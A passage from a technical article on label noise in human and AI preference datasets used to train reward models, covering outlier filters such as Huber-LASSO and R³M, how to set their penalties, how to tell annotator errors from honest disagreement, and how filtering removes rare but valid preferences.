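| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and an AI model | 118,251 | 1.4% |

The two highest figures are for datasets built from comparisons, while the other three datasets have ratings of individual responses. This probably explains much of the gap. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports about 169,000 pairs in HH, so the 321,600 examples appear to be single responses, each marked as chosen or rejected without the response it was compared with. A good response is labeled "rejected" whenever the other one is better. If both responses in each pair come from the same quality distribution, those above the median lose a quarter of the time on average, even when the annotators make no mistakes.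 A classifier that perfectly separated responses above the median from those below it would therefore disagree with 25% of the labels.

Disagreement between annotators on HH doesn't directly measure the share of bad labels, because careful people also disagree. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample again, they disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons. Two careful people would disagree equally often if each independently picked the stronger response 75.5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 75.5% rate for a typical score difference of 1.1, without any bad labels.

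*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25% of HH is contaminated, while R³M flagged only 1.2%. Nobody knows the true rate, and the 25% estimate depends on how well the trained model used to calculate it describes clean preferences.

No calculation on the labels alone can settle which estimate is closest. Pan and colleagues note that noise rates are generally not identifiable from noisy labels. If careful annotators prefer A with probability p, and slips reverse a share ρ of labels, the share recorded for A is

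(1 − 2ρ)p + ρ.

The same data, a recorded share of 73%, could arise if p is 73% and nobody slipped, if p is 80% with 12% slips, or if A is indisputably better and 27% of the labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues therefore assume access to a few clean labels, which they suggest getting from experts or repeated annotation. In their simulations, which reserved 5% of the training data as clean, it also helped to let the error rate vary between responses. On HelpSteer, using a single rate for the whole dataset instead cut the R² on clean test ratings from 0.34 to 0.10. A dataset with 10% of its labels corrupted overall might have 2% corrupted on simple factual prompts and 30% on long technical ones, so a single penalty would suit neither group.

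The simplest check is to mix in some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response against one on the wrong subject. Careful annotators almost never disagree on these, so the share of wrong answers estimates the slip rate. About 860 such labels are enough to measure a 10% rate to within two percentage points. The estimate is likely to be a lower limit, because tired annotators probably slip more often on difficult pairs. It also doesn't include errors from mistaken beliefs that many annotators share.

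Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who have no preference. Neither choice is an error for these annotators, so a corruption rate isn't meaningful for their labels.

### Errors shared by AI labellers

The low figure for UltraFeedback doesn't show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. A single AI model is likely to have the same biases throughout a dataset, and a classifier can learn them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes AI judges as often favouring long answers that contain factual errors. If a judge always does this, its mistakes are predictable from the text, and neither Cleanlab nor an outlier variable in a reward model will detect them.

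Adding more AI labels may not help. Suppose each pair has five labels and each label is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.9% of pairs. If three of the five come from the same AI model and always agree, the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs, because the other two can't outvote them. Huber-LASSO's second condition fails on all of those pairs. At λ = 1, the filter would flag every label that disagreed with the AI model, including all the correct labels on those pairs.

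This can happen even in data bought as human judgements, since crowdworkers may paste in answers from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect unreliable labellers. It tests the method on 3,459 social media comments that five workers each judged for toxicity, and on comparisons between AI-written answers, with about 180 questions per labeller. Detecting unreliable labellers is better here than looking for outlying labels, because copied answers may agree with each other and form the majority.

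Human labels on a random sample can reveal shared AI errors, but small samples give rough estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two AI judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of chatbots, it uses a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rate for each possible human choice. The largest comparison has 494 votes, which leaves about 49 for estimating the two rates. If those votes split evenly between the two choices, an error rate of 30% would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The paper also treats a single person's vote as the truth, so it counts genuine disagreement between people as judge error.

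### Setting the penalty from the data

Huber's own approach is to estimate the noise level τ along with the scores and set λ = 1.35τ. For normally distributed noise, this keeps about 95% of the precision of least squares while limiting the influence of outliers. (The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper adds τ to the objective once per comparison. Combined with 1.35, this makes a noise level of zero the best answer for any data. Adding 0.36τ per comparison instead gives the right scale for normal noise.)

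The rule's threshold of 1.35τ is reasonable for limiting the influence of labels but much too low for deleting them. Even in clean data with normal noise, 18% of labels have an error larger than that. Xu and colleagues found that the rule works only when outliers are sparse enough.

On repeated ±1 labels, the rule can also switch abruptly from flagging nothing to flagging every minority label. Suppose every pair has many labels and the same majority share. With the corrected formula, Huber's estimate flags nothing if that share is below 72%. Above 72%, the estimated noise level drops to zero, because the scores can match all the majority labels exactly, and the method flags every dissenting label. Careful annotators split 73 to 27 at a score difference of 1, so the rule would delete all of the minority labels even if nobody had made a mistake.

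Cross-validation normally hides some of the data, fits the model to the rest, and keeps the setting that best predicts the hidden part. This breaks down here because each label has its own outlier variable, and hiding the label removes all information about it. Xu and colleagues get around the problem with random projections:

1. Take the cyclic component of the data and form random weighted sums of its entries, so that each sum carries some information about every label.
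2. Set some of the sums aside.
3. For each candidate penalty, estimate the outlier variables from the remaining sums.
4. Choose the penalty whose outlier variables best predict the sums set aside.

They report that this works when outliers are rare and large, but may fail when outliers are numerous and small. It can't work without loops, because then there is no cyclic component to divide up. The penalty that predicts best may also flag far too many labels. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues tuned an R³M-style penalty for prediction on clean labels, and the method flagged 35% of the correct labels.

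For ±1 labels, Xu and colleagues' simple setting of λ = 1 flags every label that disagrees with the fitted ranking, so it suits only data on which careful people never disagree.

### Setting the penalty from a known corruption rate

Another option is to flag a fixed percentage, such as the 5% of labels whose outlier variables become non-zero first. This is easy to explain and limits how much data is lost, but the percentage is a guess. Removing 5% of a dataset of 100,000 labels discards at least 3,000 good labels if 2% of the labels are bad, and leaves at least 15,000 bad ones if 20% are bad.

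The guess matters in practice. The method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* sets aside a fixed share of the data during training. With simulated errors, it worked best when that share was close to the true error rate. For real data, the paper takes the share from Cleanlab, which would mean setting aside 39% of HH.

If the corruption rate ρ is known and slips are equally likely on every pair, a simple calculation gives the penalty. Let q be the probability that a careful annotator picks the weaker response. A label for the weaker response is a slip with probability proportional to ρ(1 − q) and honest with probability proportional to (1 − ρ)q. These are equal when q = ρ, so such a label is more likely to be a slip than honest only if q < ρ. When q = ρ, the total share of labels for the weaker response is 2ρ(1 − ρ).

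| Corruption rate | Score difference above which dissent is probably wrong | Share dissenting at that difference | λ for a reward model | λ for many labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 18% | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 32% | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 42% | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The reward-model column uses R³M's rule, which flags a label when its probability is below 1 − λ. The column assumes that the probabilities match the observed frequencies, apply to labels the model hasn't seen, and come from ordinary training, since training with R³M at these penalties would change them. The last column uses the result that a dissenting label has a residual of twice the majority share. With only four or five labels per pair, that share is too uncertain for the rule to be reliable.

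The penalty should be lower when more labels are corrupted, because a minority label is then more likely to be an error, even on fairly close pairs. If the penalty stays fixed, the method can stop flagging labels altogether as corruption rises. Suppose slips reverse 15% of labels at random. Even the most lopsided pairs then have 15% dissent, so a model that matches these frequencies never gives a label a probability below 15%, and at λ = 0.85 it flags nothing. At λ = 0.75, it flags nothing once the corruption rate reaches 25%. R³M's low flagged share for HH is therefore no evidence that HH has few bad labels.

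### Using the order of the flags

When the corruption rate is unknown, Xu and colleagues recommend looking at the order in which labels are flagged as the penalty falls. They find that this order is still informative even when cross-validation fails, and a team can use it to decide which labels to check first.

The order in which labels are flagged is much less useful when each pair has few labels. With four labels per pair, as in MultiPref, every lone dissenter on a 3–1 pair has a residual of 1.5, so thousands of labels are flagged at the same time.

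The order also doesn't show where to stop. To find out, the team has to divide it into bands, such as the first 1% of labels, the next 1% and so on, and have several careful people rejudge a random sample from each band without seeing the original label. The team can then set the penalty where the share of confirmed errors becomes too low to justify removing the labels. With 100 labels sampled per band, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Labels that lie on no loop are never flagged, whatever the penalty, so they need a separate random sample.

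## Telling errors from honest disagreement

Suppose 66% of the labels on a pair favour response A. Honest variation alone could explain this, and so could a 70% preference with slips reversing 10% of the labels (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66). It could also happen if 66% of annotators always prefer A and the other 34% always prefer B. Only the slips need cleaning, but the labels look the same in all three cases. With one label per pair, a team can't estimate this share, and buying more anonymous labels would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

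### What repeated judgements add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous labels leave open. They describe each pair by three numbers:

- μ is the share of labels for A minus the share for B.
- τ measures lasting differences between annotators. It is the variance, across annotators, of the average label each would give if asked many times.
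- α is the share of answers that would be a tie or an abstention if the form allowed one.

Anonymous two-way labels determine μ, but α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything up to 1 − α − μ². For a 66% majority, μ is 0.32, so as many as 68% of the answers could be guesses. If none are, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. If two explanations predict the same labels, any rule for choosing between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

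Asking the same person twice narrows the possibilities. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the chance of two different people disagreeing, minus the chance of one person contradicting themselves, equals τ/2. All of these cases produce a 66% majority:

| What lies behind the majority | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 66% of the time | 45% | 45% |
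| Everyone picks A 70% of the time, and slips reverse 10% of labels | 45% | 45% |
| 32% always prefer A, and 68% have no preference and guess | 45% | 34% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B, and slips reverse 10% of labels | 45% | 18% |
| 66% always prefer A, and 34% always prefer B | 45% | 0% |

Repeated labels reveal lasting differences between annotators, but they can't separate slips from honest variation within one person, as the top two rows of the table show. To tell these apart, a team needs an outside estimate of the slip rate, for example from pairs with an obvious answer. A "no preference" button would show which annotators are guessing.

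The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so someone who remembers their first answer will look too consistent. Someone who always clicks left will also look perfectly consistent unless the responses swap sides. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addressed both problems by repeating pairs after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But those annotators rated how similar two responses were, and preferences may be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people after three days. They chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first called a response much better, but only 59% if they had called it slightly better. The retest had only 75 comparisons, so the gap could be chance.

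Measuring τ for every pair would be far too expensive. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 repeats. But the same formula holds for averages over many pairs, so a few hundred repeats could show whether disagreement on, say, coding prompts mostly reflects lasting differences between people.

### The cost of deleting honest labels

If 100 careful labels split 73 to 27 in favor of A, the estimated margin is log(73/27), or 1.0. If a filter deletes ten of the 27 dissenting labels, the margin rises to log(73/17), or 1.46, as if 81% of annotators had preferred A. Deleting 20 instead raises it to 2.34.

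A still ranks above B, but the larger margin distorts comparisons with other qualities. Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up the values of its qualities, with a friendly tone worth 1.0 and a correct date worth 1.2. If the filter inflates the value of tone to 1.46, the model will score a friendly response with the wrong date higher than a plain one with the right date.

Deleting labels can help when some are slips, but only if not too many are deleted. In the example with a 70% preference and 10% slips, only seven of the 34 labels for B are slips, as are three of the labels for A. Deleting any six labels for B would bring the margin close to its correct value of 0.85.

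If groups of annotators have different tastes, a single margin can mislead even before any filtering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the average reward across people can't be learned from anonymous preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a margin of 1 and 30% prefer B by a margin of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their labels favour A by 53 to 47, even though B's average reward is higher by 0.2. Deleting labels for B would increase the error.

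### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, the four annotators on each pair could rate one response significantly or slightly better than the other, or call the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

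A pair is divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

To find out why, the team read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the authors then classified 50 more from each, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6). Many pairs had more than one cause. The main ones were:

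| Cause | Share of divided pairs, MultiPref | Share of divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two responses that refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

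The last row gives the share of divided pairs in which a response contained a hallucination, broken output or some other error. This differs from the share of bad labels because annotators may have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. In both datasets, divided pairs with such an error make up between 5% and 6% of all pairs (39% × 14% and 24% × 24%). If a filter deleted the minority's labels from every divided pair, most of the pairs it affected would be ones in which the researchers found no factual or technical error.

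The evidence about what causes disagreement is weaker than the table suggests, because the responses can't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly. Most pairs differ in length or formatting, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. Classifying some pairs on which annotators agreed would have shown how often these differences occur without causing disagreement. The results still make it hard to defend treating all dissent as error.

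### Reward models are just as confident on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to see whether they would be less confident when people disagreed. One version learned from the majority's choice on each pair and another from every individual label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own preferred response on held-out pairs:

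| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators are divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators have strong opposing preferences | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on all the labels made the models less confident overall, but they were still about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where annotators agreed.

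This is a problem for any filter that uses a reward model's probabilities. At a penalty of 0.75, R³M flags a label if its probability is below 25%. On divided pairs, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels gives the response it rejects an average probability of about 20%, so R³M would flag many labels that favor that response. The model trained on all labels gives the rejected response about 34%, which is above the threshold. It is therefore better to train the detector on individual labels when they are available.

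Asking an AI judge to check the flagged labels doesn't reliably separate errors from honest disagreement. In a test on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. An AI judge's agreement with the majority is therefore poor evidence that the dissenting annotators made a mistake.

### Distributional reward models

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds about equal from one that splits people into opposing camps. The team's alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores. Their mean-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. The difference between two responses' scores then predicts the label:

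- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls a tie.
- From 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction, the annotator has a slight preference.
- Beyond that, the annotator has a significant preference.

Suppose two responses have the same mean score and their scores vary independently. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts only 19% ties, with 24% of annotators strongly preferring each response. Training fits these predicted shares to the annotators' actual labels. It also allows for correlation between the two scores, since annotators tend to rate similar responses alike.

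To find divided pairs, the team looks for a small difference in means and a large spread. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The test was how well each model could tell divided pairs from the rest, measured by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for detecting bad labels:

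| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved on ordinary reward models by about 0.16 on each dataset. The mean-variance model did this without losing accuracy at predicting preferences, while the classifier lost about two points.

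Much of the gain comes from the ordinary models starting slightly below chance. An AUROC of 0.648 means the classifier ranks a random divided pair above a random agreed one only 65% of the time. That is good enough to help choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to decide which dissenting labels to delete.

### The blurred image

Xu and colleagues followed up one disagreement by collecting new judgements. Online raters had compared two degraded versions of the same picture, one blurred and the other with blocky artefacts in the background. Seven raters preferred the blocky version and four the blurred one. Least squares also ranked the blocky version higher. After the team removed the 5% of labels flagged first, the blurred version scored slightly higher, at 0.286 against 0.270.

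The team then asked 20 more people to judge the two pictures carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred version. The filtered ranking had predicted this preference better than the 11 direct votes had, because it also used comparisons with other versions of the picture.

The seven raters weren't necessarily careless. The team suggests that people who looked at the foreground disliked the blur, while people who looked at the whole picture noticed the blocks. This is a guess, because nobody asked the raters what they had looked at, but four of the 20 careful viewers also preferred the blocky version.

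The two groups of raters may also have differed. If 80% of the online raters had shared the laboratory group's preference, seven or more of 11 would have chosen the blocky version only about once in 500 tries. The instruction to judge carefully or the viewing conditions may have changed what people noticed. Clearer instructions about whether to judge the foreground or the whole image might have prevented much of the disagreement.

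### Other evidence about a flagged label

The time an annotator takes can expose some careless labels. Two responses of 300 words each take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so someone who chooses after eight seconds hasn't read both. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the pair may have been difficult or the annotator may have taken a break.

A short written reason from the annotator is often more useful. "B invents a source" is a claim somebody can check, while "B is too long" is a matter of taste. If the reason supports the rejected response, the annotator probably clicked the wrong button. Reasons take time to collect, though, and annotators sometimes make them up after choosing.

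Recording which annotator gave each label lets researchers check whether an annotator's disagreements with the others follow a pattern. If nearly all of them involve responses with tables, that suggests a preference about tables. If they are scattered across questions with obvious answers, carelessness is more likely.

Annotators can give inconsistent answers without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave no real basis for a preference, and that in 14 the annotator had weighed legitimate considerations differently each time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.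 Only four cases looked like confusion about the task. The researchers classified the cases by reading them, so the numbers are rough.

Consistency doesn't prove that an annotator understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the project meant something else. Interviews, or comparisons of how different groups answer the same items, are better ways to find such misunderstandings.

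### Detecting biased annotators

Position bias is unusually strong evidence of carelessness. If the software places responses on the left or right at random, no preference about their content can explain why someone keeps choosing the left.

A simple cut-off on how often annotators choose the left response will wrongly flag some careful ones. If 6,400 careful annotators each judge 100 pairs with the left-right order randomized, about 11 of them will choose the left response at least 65 times by chance.

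In their 2016 work on annotators, Xu and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged annotators who are actually unbiased. They use the Huber-LASSO model, but with one outlier variable per annotator instead of one per comparison:

Y = θ(i) − θ(j) + γ(annotator) + ε,

where i is the item on the left. A positive γ means that the annotator favours the left, whatever is there. To decide which annotators to flag, the method compares each γ with a decoy, called a knockoff:

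1. For each annotator, construct a decoy variable that is correlated with the other variables in the same way as the real one, but has no effect of its own on the labels.
2. Fit the model with the real variables and decoys together, lowering the penalty gradually. Record the penalty at which each variable becomes non-zero.
3. Give each annotator a score equal to the higher of their two penalties. Make it positive if the real variable came first and negative if the decoy did.
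4. For a 10% target, find the lowest cut-off t at which the number of scores at or below −t is at most 10% of the number at or above t. Flag the annotators with scores of at least t.

For an unbiased annotator, the decoy and the real variable are equally likely to come first, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of false alarms among the large positive ones. If 20 annotators score above the cut-off and two score below the negative of the cut-off, about two of the 20 flags are probably wrong. A stricter version adds one to the number of negative scores, which guarantees that the false discovery rate stays within the target.

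The team tested the method on 150 simulated annotators, 50 of them biased, with a 10% target for false flags. Depending on the settings, it found an average of 48.4 to 50 of the biased annotators, and 9.7% to 12.6% of its flags were false. It worked even when the unbiased annotators made errors on 40% of their comparisons. But this also shows its main limitation, which is that it looks only for position bias and will miss an annotator who clicks at random without favouring a side.

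On the photographs of people of known age, the method flagged 17 of 94 annotators. Three had clicked only one side, but others were less obvious, including one with 213 left clicks and 66 right clicks. The 17 had supplied about 12% of the labels. The team then refitted the scores, subtracting each flagged annotator's estimated bias instead of deleting their labels. The corrected ranking agreed better with the true ages, mostly because it changed the order of people close in age.

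Some of the other flags are less convincing. In a survey about which universities were more attractive, the method flagged 36 of 340 annotators, including one who had made a single comparison. A team should require a minimum number of labels from an annotator before acting on such a flag.

The method also needs the number of labels to be at least the number of items plus twice the number of annotators. A dataset with one label per pair and new responses in every pair cannot meet this condition, because it has twice as many items as labels. A team with such data can still count left and right clicks if the software randomised and recorded the positions.

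### Annotators who differ in reliability

Annotators can differ in reliability as well as in bias towards one side. A Bradley–Terry model can give each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the margin. For a margin of 2, an annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the stronger response 88% of the time, one with 0.3 picks it 65% of the time, and one with 0 is guessing. A negative number fits an annotator with the opposite taste just as well as a saboteur. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models of this kind could accommodate many inconsistencies, but they argue that people with no preference need different treatment from people whose answers depend on the wording, and that extra parameters don't provide it.

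Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the ranking that agrees with as many individual comparisons as possible, without estimating each rater's reliability or comparing one rater's scores with another's. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the share of pairs in the wrong order shrinks towards zero, even if some raters are much more reliable than others.

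The method's main assumption is that every rater is more likely than not to order any two items according to one shared ranking. A rater who gets close pairs right 55% of the time satisfies it, but one who consistently prefers the item that most people rank lower does not. The method therefore handles differences in skill better than differences in taste. Zhang and Chen apply it to tennis results and sushi preferences, and the assumption seems easier to defend for tennis.

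### When dissent is probably a mistake

Some prompts have a correct answer, and dissent on these is much more likely to be an error. Suppose five annotators choose between two answers, and each independently has an 80% chance of choosing the correct one. When they split 4–1, the lone dissenter is wrong about 98% of the time. Removing that label is sensible, but removing the dissenting label from a 4–1 split over writing style would usually discard an honest opinion.

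Ghafouri and colleagues say that disagreement mostly reflects random error when annotators understand the question the same way, have stable views about it, and use a form that records those views without distortion. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

When questions have correct answers, annotators' accuracy can also be measured without knowing those answers. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three informative noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates. Suppose three annotators answer the same two-choice questions, their errors are independent, and each annotator's error rate is the same whichever answer is correct. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. If each is right more often than wrong, their accuracies must be 95%, 90% and 80%. *Towards the Identifiability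 in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) points out that the theorem requires every annotator's label to be informative on every item, so it doesn't apply if any annotator is guessing. If the questions were about taste, the same calculation would wrongly treat people with unusual preferences as inaccurate.

The majority is unreliable on questions that most annotators get wrong. If each annotator has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw in a difficult proof, the lone dissenter in a 4–1 split is right 77% of the time. For calculations, code and factual claims, a team should check the answer directly where it can, and use the filter to decide which pairs to check first.

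## What the filter does to rare but valid preferences

Sparse-outlier methods remove the labels with the largest residuals first. A dissenting label's residual is twice the share of annotators on the other side, so the rarer a view is, the sooner its labels are removed. At a penalty of 1.5, the filter keeps labels from a view that 30% of annotators hold, because their residual is 1.4, but removes labels from a view that 5% hold, because their residual is 1.9.

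### An example with 10,000 labels

Suppose 10,000 labels compare a table version of a response with a plain-text version, and most annotators prefer the table. The 800 labels for plain text all have the same residual, although 500 come from screen-reader users who prefer that format and 300 are mistakes by people who meant to choose the table.

The 800 labels have tied residuals, so if the team removes 500 of them, the filter has to choose at random. On average it removes 500 × 300/800, or about 188 errors, along with 312 valid labels. Its precision, the share of removed labels that are errors, is 37.5%, and the minority loses 62.5% of its labels. About 95% of random draws would remove between 174 and 201 errors. A smaller quota would remove fewer of the minority's labels, but its average precision would be the same. A penalty can't separate tied labels, so it would flag either all 800 or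 none.

The filter leaves the fitted margin about as inaccurate as before. Without the slips, 9,500 labels would favour the table and 500 would favour plain text, giving a margin of log(19), or 2.94. The slips reduce the margin to 2.44, which is 0.50 too low, and the filter then raises it to 3.42, which is 0.48 too high. A second pass with the same quota would remove every remaining label for plain text.

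Real data could be worse for the minority. Slips happen on all kinds of pairs, including close ones, where their residuals are small, but a preference that nearly everyone else rejects always has large residuals. If only 150 of the 300 slips had residuals as large as the minority's, the 500 labels removed would include about 115 errors and 385 valid labels.

### When the reward model can learn the difference

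A reward model takes the text as input, so it might learn when the minority's preference applies, but only if something in the prompt separates the minority's cases from the majority's. If the only clue is the layout of the responses, learning makes the filter more likely to flag the minority's labels. Before the model learns that tables usually win, it gives every label in the example a probability of about 50%. Afterward, it gives the labels that favor plain text a probability of about 8%, and R³M flags them at a penalty of 0.75.

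Now suppose 400 of the 500 valid labels come from prompts where the user mentions a screen reader, and nearly all labels on such prompts favour plain text. The model can learn this exception and give those 400 labels a high probability.

| Situation, with 500 labels removed | Errors removed | Minority labels removed | Other good labels removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 residuals equal | 188 | 312 | 0 | 37.5% |
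| Half the errors have smaller residuals | 115 | 385 | 0 | 23% |
| The prompt explains 400 of the minority labels | 300 | 100 | 100 | 60% |

At a penalty of 0.75, the filter keeps a minority's labels if they make up at least a quarter of the labels on the prompts that the model recognises. The model also needs enough examples to learn the exception, and the rarest preferences are the least likely to have them.

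### Suppressing dissent or training on it

Whether a contradicted label counts as an error depends on what the researchers take the true preference to be. Pan and colleagues describe annotators who value emotional validation and may choose a response that the "true preference" ranks lower. If the goal were to learn what comforts people, those annotators would be the ones to trust.

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly groups annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences" together as minority samples. Its method for training image generators, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of both. In one example, the dataset records the right-hand picture as the winner, but 18 of the 25 people surveyed preferred the left. The method would ideally suppress the recorded label, even though the other seven people agreed with it.

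Adaptive-DPO saves copies of the model at several points in training and calculates each label's margin under every copy. It multiplies the variance of these margins by a measure of how strongly the copies contradict the label, then gives the label a training weight of 1/(1 + ku), where u is the product. With k = 10, the team's setting for the smaller of its two generators, a u of 0.1 halves the weight. The paper calls the two measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses information about annotators. If every copy contradicts a label by exactly the same margin, the variance is zero and the label keeps its full weight.

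The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 human choices between images. On validation prompts, ordinary DPO scored 0.16 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of quality, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43. When they reversed 30% of the labels at random, the scores fell to −0.05 and 0.31. The gain was smaller on SDXL, a larger generator, where DPO scored 0.87 and Adaptive-DPO 0.95 without the reversed labels.

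These results support the method as a defence against errors. They can't show how much it disadvantages people with unusual tastes, because all four of the team's measures give an image one score for everybody. The random reversals don't test this either, and the team acknowledges that real minority labels are distributed differently.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues use contradicted labels for almost the opposite purpose. They train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They first score every pair with a general-purpose reward model, then keep the country's labels that this model contradicts and drop those it already predicts.

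The team gives different weights to the labels it keeps. If the general model gives a label a margin of −1, its weight is e^(−1), or 0.37, and at −3 it is 0.05. The team reasons that a label is more likely to be an error the more strongly the general model contradicts it. The filter is based on the same reasoning, but it would delete the label, while the weight only reduces its influence.

With a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the average accuracies across the seven countries were:

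| Training data | Accuracy on all the country's test labels | Accuracy on test labels that the general model contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All the country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Contradicted labels only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicted labels only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Equal weights gave a result below chance. A model that reversed every judgement of the general model would score 41.4%, and training only on the general model's mistakes seems to have produced a model that does nearly the same. So a team that recovers minority labels from a filter shouldn't train on them alone.

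The weighted version beat training on everything by only 0.6 points, though it used about half the data. With a larger model, Tülu 3, it did 1.5 points worse. A better argument for keeping contradicted labels is that when Oh and colleagues kept 58% of the labels, accuracy was 63.7% if they chose the labels by their rule and 60.3% if they chose them at random.

However, contradicted labels don't necessarily reflect rare or cultural preferences. The general model's predictions contradicted about 41% of the test labels, and much of that is presumably honest variation. The team warns against treating these labels as a country's authentic values and notes that countries contain minorities too.

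Some developers flip contradicted labels instead of deleting them. Flipping harms a minority more than deletion does, because the dataset then records the opposite of what the annotator chose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward-model project that flips labels. People who checked a sample agreed with 57% of the flips made with one filtering model and 61% of those made with another.

### What a single winner leaves out

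A dataset that records only one winner per prompt can lose acceptable answers before anyone filters it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in Malaysia. Its example is the country's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Twenty participants judged responses to 107 prompts drawn from Malaysian online discussions. For each prompt, three judges marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had support from two or more judges, so choosing one winner would discard a response that most judges accepted. The third response in each set won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

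Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent draw with that probability, 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported responses, close to the 79% observed. That 79% therefore reflects how readily people accept answers, and doesn't by itself show that groups of participants share different interpretations. The written reasons are better evidence for that. For example, participants supported one response about the use of Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

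The study shows that forced choices hide cases where someone finds both responses acceptable. That person still has to pick one, and a filter may then treat the pick as an outlier. Removing it makes the pair look more one-sided than anyone thought it was.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Instead of removing the labels that don't fit one ranking, a team can fit two. In a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, a share π of annotators use one set of scores, a, and the rest use another, b:

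P(A preferred to B) = π σ(a(A) − a(B)) + (1 − π) σ(b(A) − b(B)).

It is difficult to recover π and both sets of scores from anonymous labels. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one preference share, and 2n − 1 unknowns after fixing each group's arbitrary zero point. At least five responses are needed to have enough equations, since four give only six shares for seven unknowns and five give ten shares for nine.

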